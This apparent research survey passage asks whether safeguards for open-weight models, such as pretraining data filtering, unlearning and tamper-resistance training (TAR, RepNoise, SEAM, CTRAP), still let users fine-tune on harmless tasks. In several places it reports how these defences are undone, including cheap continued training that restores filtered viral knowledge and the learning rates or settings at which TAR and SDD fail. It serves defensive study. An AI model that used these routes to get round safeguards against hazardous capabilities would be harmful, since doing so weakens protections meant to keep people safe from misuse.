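The main UNDO experiments do not test fine-tuning on harmless tasks, which UNDO could plausibly make harder or easier. A distilled model has no hidden virology knowledge to recover, so a medical school would have to teach it all the virology it needs, and would probably need more data than with RMU. On tasks far from virology, the model might learn normally or even slightly better, because UNDO shrinks the weights. That idea comes from research on helping partly trained networks learn from new data, and weight decay experiments by Han and colleagues also linked smaller weights to better fine-tuning.

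The WMDP paper suggests that providers avoid the problem where possible by serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. It describes this as especially important for computer security, where defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. But this works only for hosted models, so it doesn't help a hospital that has to keep its data in house.

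## Does filtering dangerous material out of training data leave a model easier to adapt?

Filtering probably does little harm to a model's ability to learn other subjects later, and it seems to harm neighbouring subjects less than unlearning does. Adapting the model to the removed subject is harder, because users have to teach it things it never learned, and a modest set of task examples may not be enough. The computing this takes costs little, which helps attackers as well as vaccine researchers.

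### How filtering works

A developer can find documents to leave out of pretraining by searching for listed words or by using a classifier, a smaller model trained to tell dangerous text from harmless text. The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that combines a word list with a classifier. They used Llama 3.3 70B to compile the word list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with two or more listed terms went to the classifier, which was trained on expert-labelled examples. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

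The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of specialised and instructional material. The strict filter used the word list alone and removed 9.4% of documents in the second stage. A milder version also ran the classifier on flagged documents in that stage and removed 5.0%. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so the strict filter probably removes a good deal of harmless biology.

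A filtered model never had the dangerous knowledge and, unlike an unlearned model, wasn't trained to suppress the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. They did poorly on the same prompts after the researchers added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on text it is meant to forget. An immunologist could probably use the prompt to give a filtered model many of the facts it lacks, without training it.

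### What filtered models know at release

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it got 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. These models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and non-biological knowledge. But the researchers left MMLU's virology questions out of these tests because those questions overlap with WMDP. RMU reduced a model to chance on the same questions, so the tests omit the comparison most relevant to virologists.

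In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier they tried, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model that was almost as good. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third.

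Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in scores on prose, code, mathematics, or harmless chemistry and biology at the filtering threshold they chose. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. These results are only partly reassuring, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing on the hazardous questions and may not have had much advanced biology to lose. They left the effects of later fine-tuning to future work.

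Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge that filtering should preserve. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them, which they call token filtering. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both methods reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

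Filtering reduced performance on medical text more in larger models. The largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

### Learning harmless tasks afterwards

All of these scores were measured at release. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text, but only to see whether the hazardous knowledge would come back. It did not come back in the filtered models, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Filtering therefore withstands harmless fine-tuning, which undoes many unlearning methods. The researchers did not report how well the models learned the Wikipedia text.

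The most direct test of fine-tunability is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and others that trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, and can then estimate whether a mutation will damage the protein.

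The full dataset had about 49.5 million sequences. The researchers made four filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of sequences), and the widest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them (4.8%). They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

They then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models with LoRA on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. One training set contained 122 experiments on non-viral proteins, and a mixed set added 13 on viral proteins. The scores below, from 18 other viral experiments, measure how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with the laboratory's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The unfiltered model's scores are the filtered model's scores plus the reported gaps.

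| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on non-viral proteins | After fine-tuning on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| Filtered (widest filter) | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

The filtered model improved more than the unfiltered one in both cases. With the mixed set, its retained gain was about 226%, but it still ended up performing worse than the unfiltered model because it started much lower. The 0.063 gap was not significant in one test after correction for multiple comparisons, though its 95% confidence interval (0.033 to 0.097) excludes zero.

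On 36 experiments with non-viral proteins, the filtered model scored only 0.010 lower after mixed fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging even for users in nearby domains, because the model reads viral and non-viral proteins in the same alphabet and performs the same task on both. It is less certain that the result carries over to language models, because immunology and virology share facts as well as vocabulary. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

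A narrower filter should hinder fewer users. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing only the virus families that infect humans mostly harmed predictions for those families. Someone who studies viruses that infect bacteria would have lost little with that filter, but more with the widest one.

Another experiment suggests that filtering can sometimes make fine-tuning less effective. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The document-filtered model learned this poorly, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical words blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general questions noticeably more often.

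Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model only has to recognise words it has never learned. This explanation doesn't account for why document filtering did so much worse. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A hospital that wanted a model to handle the two subjects differently would probably have to teach it some medicine first.

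### Putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on the withheld viral sequences first and then on the laboratory measurements. It finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on viral proteins and within 0.005 on the others. If a developer has filtered out a user's field, it therefore seems better for the user to continue pretraining on ordinary material from that field before fine-tuning on the task. A clinic with a few hundred labelled cases could not expect those cases to teach the model both the field and the task.

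Three studies allow rough estimates of the extra training a filtered model needs. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and measured how much text from PubMed, an archive of medical papers, a filtered model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The estimate for O'Brien and colleagues is the length of their longest fine-tuning run, which Maiwald and colleagues treat as an upper limit for recovery.

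| Study and model size | Removed subject | Extra training to match the unfiltered model (tokens) | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million | 0.0005% | Not given |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Up to 305 million | 0.06% | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.2 to 0.4% | $47 to $79 |

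The three estimates differ enormously, probably because the studies use different definitions of matching. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which may take only about 75,000 words, but to answer questions about viruses it has to learn facts. All three estimates also compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one that has had no extra training. Someone who trained the unfiltered model on the same text would still have a better model for a while.

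Restoring the viral knowledge in the 650-million-parameter protein models also slightly worsened their predictions for non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

It is unclear how model size affects the extra training that filtered models need. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. Rathi and Radford found the reverse for language models, but they gave larger models more pretraining, while the protein models all had the same amount. Both studies used models much smaller than the open models that companies now adapt.

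### The same door for attackers

When O'Brien and colleagues published their work, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). That now seems too strong, since Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, where they acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning.

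O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering favours legitimate users, because an immunologist can train on published papers while an attacker needs a specialised collection.

The advantage largely disappears for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do much of the engineering and urges developers of biological models that could have dangerous uses to add other safeguards.

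The evidence from genome models is similar but weaker. Evo 2 learns from DNA, and its developers trained it without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that later training partly restored the model's ability with these viruses, and they warn that limiting this ability may also hold back vaccine design. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the loss remained.

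For now, few biologists have to work around filtered training data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of notable biological models other than language models. Researchers and anyone else who wants a model trained on viral proteins can usually find one.

### Is filtering the kindest safeguard?

Glarou and Jaggi offer the cleanest comparison, because they applied several safeguards to models of the same design. They added one of these, RMU, to a model trained on data from which medical documents had been filtered out. Their own method, DETER, also starts from filtered documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical text, which trains the model to predict that text badly. The figures are for models with about 1 billion parameters.

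| Safeguard | Rise in error on biology questions | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Document filtering did the least damage to biology and left medicine the easiest to learn. The comparison with DETER is the most informative because both models missed the same documents, but only the DETER model was also trained to suppress medical knowledge. It needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up. Deliberate suppression was therefore a much larger obstacle here than missing knowledge, which was a fairly small one by itself. However, these are small models, and text about medicine is easier to find than text about most restricted subjects.

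The table can't show how filtering compares with unlearning alone, because its RMU model had never seen the filtered documents. Rathi and Radford seem to have applied RMU to an unfiltered model, and the order reversed. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up on medical text, and the model with medical words blanked out needed 13 times as many. This fits the small language experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a model that had only been trained to suppress its Korean learned it faster than one that had never seen any.

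Whether filtering interferes least with adaptation depends on what the user wants to teach the model. The removed subject may be easier to restore after unlearning than after filtering. Filtering looks better for neighbouring subjects, where RMU did more damage at release. Neither method seems to do much harm in distant subjects.

The evidence on neighbouring subjects still mostly concerns what models know, not how fast they learn. O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could test learning speed for far less than the models cost to train. They could fine-tune both on the same immunology papers and compare their scores on new questions.

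## Do models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning still learn harmless tasks?

In published tests, most models given tamper-resistance training learn harmless tasks about as well as undefended models when the tasks are easy or very different from the harmful data. This is the safeguard one would most expect to interfere with harmless training, because developers use it to make a model hard to train on harmful data. The main doubts are about TAR, whose one test on a harmless task provides little evidence, and about users whose harmless data resemble the harmful data, a case researchers have barely tested.

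### Blocking one task and keeping another

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to keep a model useful for a desired task while making it no better a starting point for a harmful task than a network with random weights. They used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender.

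The method simulates an attacker during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 16 steps to predict gender. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the copy predicts gender poorly even after that fine-tuning, while also training the model to predict professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect after fine-tuning.

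To test the block, Henderson and colleagues searched 50 fine-tuning configurations for the one that worked best for the attacker, and repeated the search six times. The blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random network, however many examples it had. It learned to identify professions from a few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny did.

Both tasks use the same biographies, so this is decent evidence that a defence can separate two tasks that share their text. But the second result is unsurprising, because the defence had already trained the model on professions. The researchers left for future work the question of whether a blocked model can still learn desired tasks that were not part of its training. That is the more important question for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot list every harmless use in advance.

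Image models have similar defences. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, SOPHON extends the approach to small image classifiers and image generators. IMMA is designed to stop people from fine-tuning image generators on unwanted content, such as imitations of an artist's style.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the version that restricts biology, the procedure is as follows:

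1. Install an ordinary safeguard by training the model until forget-set text produces random internal activity.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how uncertain the copy is about the next token in other forget-set text.
4. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it more uncertain, and apply that change to the original weights.
5. In the same update, adjust the original weights to preserve performance on the retain set.
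6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 750 rounds, varying the attacks.

Step 4 is a shortcut. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which would be too expensive for a model of this size. The full objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

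Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model, run on the held-out forget-set text $D_{\text{TR}}$, spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on that text. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts toward the total.

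Tamirisa and colleagues chose uncertainty as the target because maximising the attacker's error, as Henderson and colleagues had done, worked badly. The error shot up in the first few steps of an attack and then came back down.

The retain loss applies to the model before any fine-tuning, so it protects the model's performance at release. Nothing in the objective rewards the model for learning from harmless data.

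### The economics test

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics text to check that the models could still learn. They measured accuracy on MMLU's economics questions and on the WMDP questions for the restricted subject.

| TAR version | Economics before (%) | Economics after (%) | WMDP before (%) | WMDP after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
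| Chemical security | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Both models improved by four or five points without regaining much hazardous knowledge. However, the comparison includes no untreated control, so it doesn't show how much the original Llama would have gained from the same text. Some of the improvement may also be recovery, because TAR had lowered general accuracy on MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity version and from 68.2% to 56.5% in the chemical version.

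The learning rate is a more serious problem. The economics runs used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the attacks TAR simulated for these two models. Two of the 26 test attacks on the biosecurity model used the same low rate with forget-set text. They raised its WMDP score to 60% and 61%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%, so TAR did little to prevent harmful learning at this rate. The economics result shows that the model can learn economics when the defence is barely working, which is a much weaker finding than the paper suggests.

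A better test would use learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$, at which most of the attacks failed. The result may well be worse. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, general accuracy is low as well, which means that the attack has damaged the whole model. Two of the attacks used only retain-set text at these higher rates, and the WMDP score stayed at 24%, about the level of guessing. If general accuracy fell in these two cases too, harmless training at a normal learning rate ruined the model. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy only in general terms, so it is uncertain whether it happened here. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an early TAR model on retain-set text, it recovered the hazardous knowledge instead of collapsing, so the outcome probably depends on the training settings.

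Tamirisa and colleagues also varied $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the weight that training gives to resistance. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the average WMDP score after attacks by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%. That may be worthwhile for a very dangerous capability, since the attackers' margin over guessing shrank by about a third. Repeating the economics test at both weights would show whether fine-tunability also falls as the weight rises.

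### Losses before any fine-tuning

Outside researchers found larger losses at release than TAR's developers had. Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench, measured 18% on MMLU-Pro for the published TAR model, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama. Formatting errors account for some of this loss. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model didn't give the letter that the prompt asked for, and typically wrote out one of the options instead. In the main text, they attribute 8 points of the loss to such errors. In the appendix, they used an AI grader that ignored the format, which raised the score by 6 points, to 24%. By either estimate, most of the loss comes from wrong answers.

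Format errors could also distort a test of fine-tunability. A few hundred harmless examples might teach the TAR model to answer with a letter again, and its score would jump even if it had learned nothing about the subject.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. With two of them, Llama-3-8B models scored 7 to 9% on MMLU-Pro, close to guessing, instead of 38 to 46%. One, T-Vaccine, trains a model to keep refusing when selected layers are disturbed. Its model often copied an answer from the examples in the prompt or refused to answer. The other, CTRL, rewrites harmless training data to make safety training more durable. The rewriting may not have caused the low score, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data without it produced an equally poor model.

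Poorly chosen defence settings seem to cause some of the loss in general ability that models show at release. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR on each of three models, and the tuned defence caused a smaller loss in five of the six cases. For example, the loss from Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8. The search selected settings only for low harmfulness after a weak attack, so the smaller losses were a by-product. But none of the tuned defences withstood a full-strength attack, so developers can't yet count on getting strong protection with these smaller losses.

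### RepNoise

RepNoise has a better test of learning than TAR does. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train a model with a loss in three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first part is the ordinary prediction error on harmless examples, and reducing it preserves general ability. The second measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise, so reducing it removes structure that an attacker could build on. The third is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the goal is to remove usable information from inside the model, instead of only making its outputs safe.

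The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without RepNoise, on five tasks that required turning structured facts into sentences. They chose tasks on which the model initially did poorly. The scores measure how much the wording overlaps with reference answers, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Without RepNoise, before and after | With RepNoise, before and after | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
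| ViGGO (video games) | 19 → 83 | 20 → 83 | 98% |
| E2E (restaurants) | 20 → 74 | 25 → 74 | 91% |
| DART (general facts) | 23 → 53 | 25 → 53 | 93% |
| CACAPO (news) | 18 → 66 | 18 → 67 | 102% |
| ConvWeather (forecasts) | 6 → 25 | 8 → 25 | 89% |

The final scores are nearly identical. Retained gain is below 100% on four tasks only because the RepNoise model started slightly higher. This test also used the highest learning rate from the paper's main attacks. At that rate, RepNoise kept the harmfulness score at about 0.12, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model, so this test avoids the main weakness of the economics test. However, the tasks are still very different from anything harmful.

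In one case, harmless training also weakened RepNoise's protection. An attack normally raised the RepNoise model's harmfulness score to 0.08, but after the model had learned the CACAPO task, the same attack raised it to 0.27. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that higher learning rates, or harmful data from a different source, can defeat the defence. Fine-tunability may be easier to preserve with a defence that blocks only a narrow range of attacks.

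### Models that break under harmful training

Some newer defences let the attacker train the model but make the training ruin it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Its central loss is the similarity between two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_{\text{harmful}},\, g_{\text{harmless}})$$

Gradients set the direction of each weight update. Minimising this loss makes the gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions, so a step that reduces the error on harmful data increases it on harmless data. A second loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A third raises its initial error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

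In the strongest attack in the main comparison, SEAM's average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%. With harmless data, the defended Llama-2-7B learned about as well as the undefended one:

| Task after fine-tuning | Undefended (%) | SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
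| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

The loss on mathematics is small enough to be chance, though only repeated runs could confirm that.

CTRAP sets a more specific trap. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train a model to behave normally at its current weights, but to produce one fixed word, such as "error", after a step of harmful training:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{harmful}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

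The first term is ordinary safety training. The expression inside the second term is the model's weights after one simulated harmful step of size $\alpha$. The collapse loss is low if a model with those weights predicts the fixed word whatever the conversation is about. Since real attacks take many steps in roughly that direction, the model should get steadily worse as the attack continues.

Yi and colleagues compared CTRAP with several other defences on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 examples for harmless training, and the same learning rate for harmless and harmful training. The table shows averages across the three models, and the last column also averages across attacks with purely harmful data and attacks with mixed data.

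| Defence | SST-2 (%) | AG News (%) | GSM8K (%) | Harmful answers after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 93.0 | 85.6 | 40.7 | 25 |
| Vaccine | 90.6 | 85.5 | 36.1 | 19 |
| Booster | 92.9 | 85.6 | 43.7 | 18 |
| RepNoise | 91.6 | 85.9 | 41.1 | 23 |
| NPO | 92.5 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 18 |
| CTRAP | 93.7 | 84.9 | 40.7 | 4 |

CTRAP gave by far the best protection and, on average, matched plain safety training on harmless tasks. In mathematics, it scored 3 points lower than plain safety training on Qwen2 and 3 points higher on Gemma-2, but with 1,000 test questions, differences of that size could be chance.

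Vaccine, the forerunner of T-Vaccine, is the clearest exception, lowering the mathematics scores of all three models by 2 to 8 points. Yi and colleagues suspect the cause is Vaccine's adversarial training, which trains the model to give safe answers while disturbing its internal activity. RepNoise again did little harm to later learning, but it also gave hardly any protection in this test.

The control model in these comparisons already has safety training, so the results don't show how much protection lowers performance in total. The table also gives only final scores, so it doesn't show how much each model improved.

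*SDD* (2025), a third method with the same aim, trains the model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text. According to the paper, malicious fine-tuning then markedly reduces the model's general ability. In TamperBench, however, SDD hardly reduced harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that kept the MMLU-Pro score within a tenth of its original level, so attackers could evidently find settings that avoided the decline. TamperBench did not include SEAM or CTRAP, and both would benefit from similar outside testing.

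### When harmless data resemble harmful data

*SDD* concludes that its defence will not affect users with benign intentions. But whether a model collapses depends on the training data, not on what the user intends, and some harmless data look a lot like harmful data.

Tamirisa and colleagues warn that harmless users of a TAR model must keep forget-set material out of their training data, or the resulting model may perform poorly. This is hard to do with the biosecurity version, because its forget set was very broad. It included 7,558 passages that a language model had labelled as cellular biology, and about 54,000 more from a biology dataset by the Camel AI project. TAR's simulated attacks used this material. Immunology papers are full of cellular biology, so fine-tuning on them would closely resemble an attack. A narrower forget set would probably avoid this problem for many harmless users.

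The evidence on SEAM is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended and undefended models with LoRA on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. They then counted refusals on a different set of requests.

| Model | Safe requests refused, before and after (%) | Unsafe requests refused, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 24 → 14 | 100 → 90 |
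| SEAM | 16 → 8 | 100 → 98 |

The SEAM model learned to refuse fewer safe requests, kept almost all of its correct refusals, and did not lose general ability. This would suit a toxicology assistant that refuses too much. But learning to answer sensitive questions is easier than learning toxicology, and the experiment did not test specialist knowledge. LoRA is also a mild test of this defence, because in the paper's attacks the model collapsed under large amounts of data, high learning rates or full fine-tuning.

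Wang and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into general instructions, as might happen if a security firm's data included some working attacks. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model scored 50.8% on the general tests after fine-tuning, compared with 51.5% for the undefended model. So a moderate amount of contamination did not destroy the model, at least with the one set of training settings they tried. Yi and colleagues likewise found that CTRAP models collapse more gradually when the data is mixed. Neither result shows how well the models would learn a user's own task.

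SEAM could interfere with harmless fine-tuning in fields close to harmful ones, because the defence works well beyond the examples used to build it. Wang and colleagues built it from seven categories of harm and then attacked it with examples from seven others. At high learning rates the model still collapsed, with its general score falling to 26.6%. This is good for safety, because a developer can't anticipate every kind of harmful data, but nobody has established that harmless data from neighbouring fields doesn't trigger the same collapse.

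RepNoise may also make a model harder to train for content moderation. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. These classifiers were significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and fine-tuning the RepNoise model on harmful data did not restore the lost information. The researchers present this as evidence that the defence works, but it also suggests that the model is a worse starting point for learning to recognise threats and abuse. Fine-tuning on labelled examples might make up for this, but a direct comparison of the two models would be needed to find out.

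To test near-domain learning, researchers could add restricted material to a training set on immunology or toxicology, at perhaps 0, 1, 5 and 20% of the data. They would then compare exam scores for the defended model and a control, using learning rates at which the defence stops attacks.

If an open-weight model collapses during fine-tuning, the user would lose a training run but still have the original download, and could try again after removing suspicious examples or lowering the learning rate. Recognising the cause is harder. A model that repeats "error" has obviously failed, but a hospital whose TAR model gives mediocre answers might wrongly blame its own data. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the subjects covered by the forget set and the training settings that are known to work.

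## Can training be slowed for harmful data alone?

In principle, a developer can slow training on harmful data without slowing harmless training if the two rely on different features of the model. Nobody seems to have shown that this works when the harmful and harmless subjects are closely related. The methods researchers have tried on language models either leave most harmless learning intact but fail under longer attacks, or withstand attacks better because they disrupt all training.

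TAR and RepNoise were developed without a theory of which harmless tasks these defences would affect. Research on the shape of the loss surface offers one.

### Why some training is slow

If a model has only two weights, each setting of them can be pictured as a point on a map, with the model's error as the height of the ground there. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly steps downhill. Its speed depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. In a long, narrow valley, the ground curves sharply from side to side and hardly at all along the floor. The steps have to be short, or they overshoot and climb the opposite side, but short steps make little progress along the floor.

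The Hessian is a table of these curvatures for every pair of weights. The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, so a narrow valley has a high condition number and a round bowl has a condition number of 1. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, start from a standard result about gradient descent:

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2$$

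Here $w_0$ is the starting weights, $w_t$ the weights after $t$ steps, and $w^*$ the best possible weights. The right-hand side is an upper limit on how far $w_t$ is from $w^*$. Cutting that limit to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 44 steps if $\kappa$ is 10 and about 4,600 if $\kappa$ is 1,000.

A defender might therefore try to give harmful data a very high condition number. Although a low condition number guarantees fast training, a high one only makes slow training possible, because training can be faster than a slowly falling upper limit suggests. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10,000 but the starting point is on the valley's side, directly across from the lowest point. Only the steep direction matters then, and a single step of the right length reaches the bottom.

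The result also assumes that the surface has one lowest point and curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of a language model, so the result is best treated as a guide to what might work.

### A model with two features

Zheng and colleagues apply this idea to a simple kind of fine-tuning called linear probing. The user freezes most of the model, which turns each input into a set of features, and trains only a new final layer. If the frozen part is linear, the Hessian for the final layer is:

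$$H = \theta^\top K\, \theta$$

$K$ describes how the raw inputs vary in the user's data, and $\theta$ is the frozen part of the model. The harmful and harmless tasks have different $K$s but share $\theta$, so any change the developer makes to $\theta$ affects both.

In a hypothetical model with two independent features, the developer shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size. This multiplies the second curvature by 0.01 for every task, because $\theta$ appears twice in the formula.

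| Task | Curvatures before | $\kappa$ before | Curvatures after | $\kappa$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 and 1 | 100 | 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Harmless, relies on the second feature | 1 and 100 | 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, same features as the harmful task | 100 and 1 | 100 | 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Harmless, uses both features | 100 and 50 | 2 | 100 and 0.5 | 200 |

For the harmful task, the number of steps needed to cut the limit a hundredfold rises from about 460 to about 46,000. The first harmless task becomes easier to learn, while the second is slowed exactly as much as the harmful task. The last task is perhaps closest to the situation of an immunologist, whose work shares some features with the restricted subject. It needed about 7 steps before and now needs about 920.

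Selectivity therefore depends on how far the two tasks use different features. Zheng and colleagues likewise state that, for linear models in general, no choice of $\theta$ can make one task harder and the other easier if the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up perfectly.

### From house prices to image models

Their method trains the model with three goals: a high condition number for the harmful task, a low one for the original task, and good performance on the original task. In one experiment, they used data on house sales with 79 input features. Predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful task, and predicting the plot size stood in for the original task. The table shows how much each method multiplied the two condition numbers.

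| Method | Harmful task | Protected task |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the harmful condition number only | 90 | 72 |
| IMMA, which simulates an attack | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Full method of Zheng and colleagues | 19 | 0.05 |

Raising only the condition number for the harmful task had the largest effect on that task, but it damaged the other task almost as much. The full method lost most of that effect but was more selective. It also succeeded on all 90 pairs of tasks that the researchers built from a set of handwritten digits, while the first method failed on every pair.

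The effects were smaller in two larger image models, which are not linear. The harmful task was recognising either makes of car or the country where a photograph was taken, and its condition number rose by a factor of between 2.4 and 21. The condition number fell for ImageNet, the general image collection on which the models had originally trained. In the car experiment, one model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the other's rose by about one percentage point.

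In all of these experiments, as in the biography experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the task to be protected was specified in advance. A user's new task might rely on other features, as in the last row of the two-feature example. Linear probing is also a mild form of fine-tuning, because it leaves the features unchanged, while LoRA and full fine-tuning can change them.

The method also did not transfer well to a language model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* adapted it to Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the resulting model on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 28% of test prompts, compared with 24% for a model with plain safety training. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they may not have found the best way to adapt this one.

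### Flattening the harmful loss

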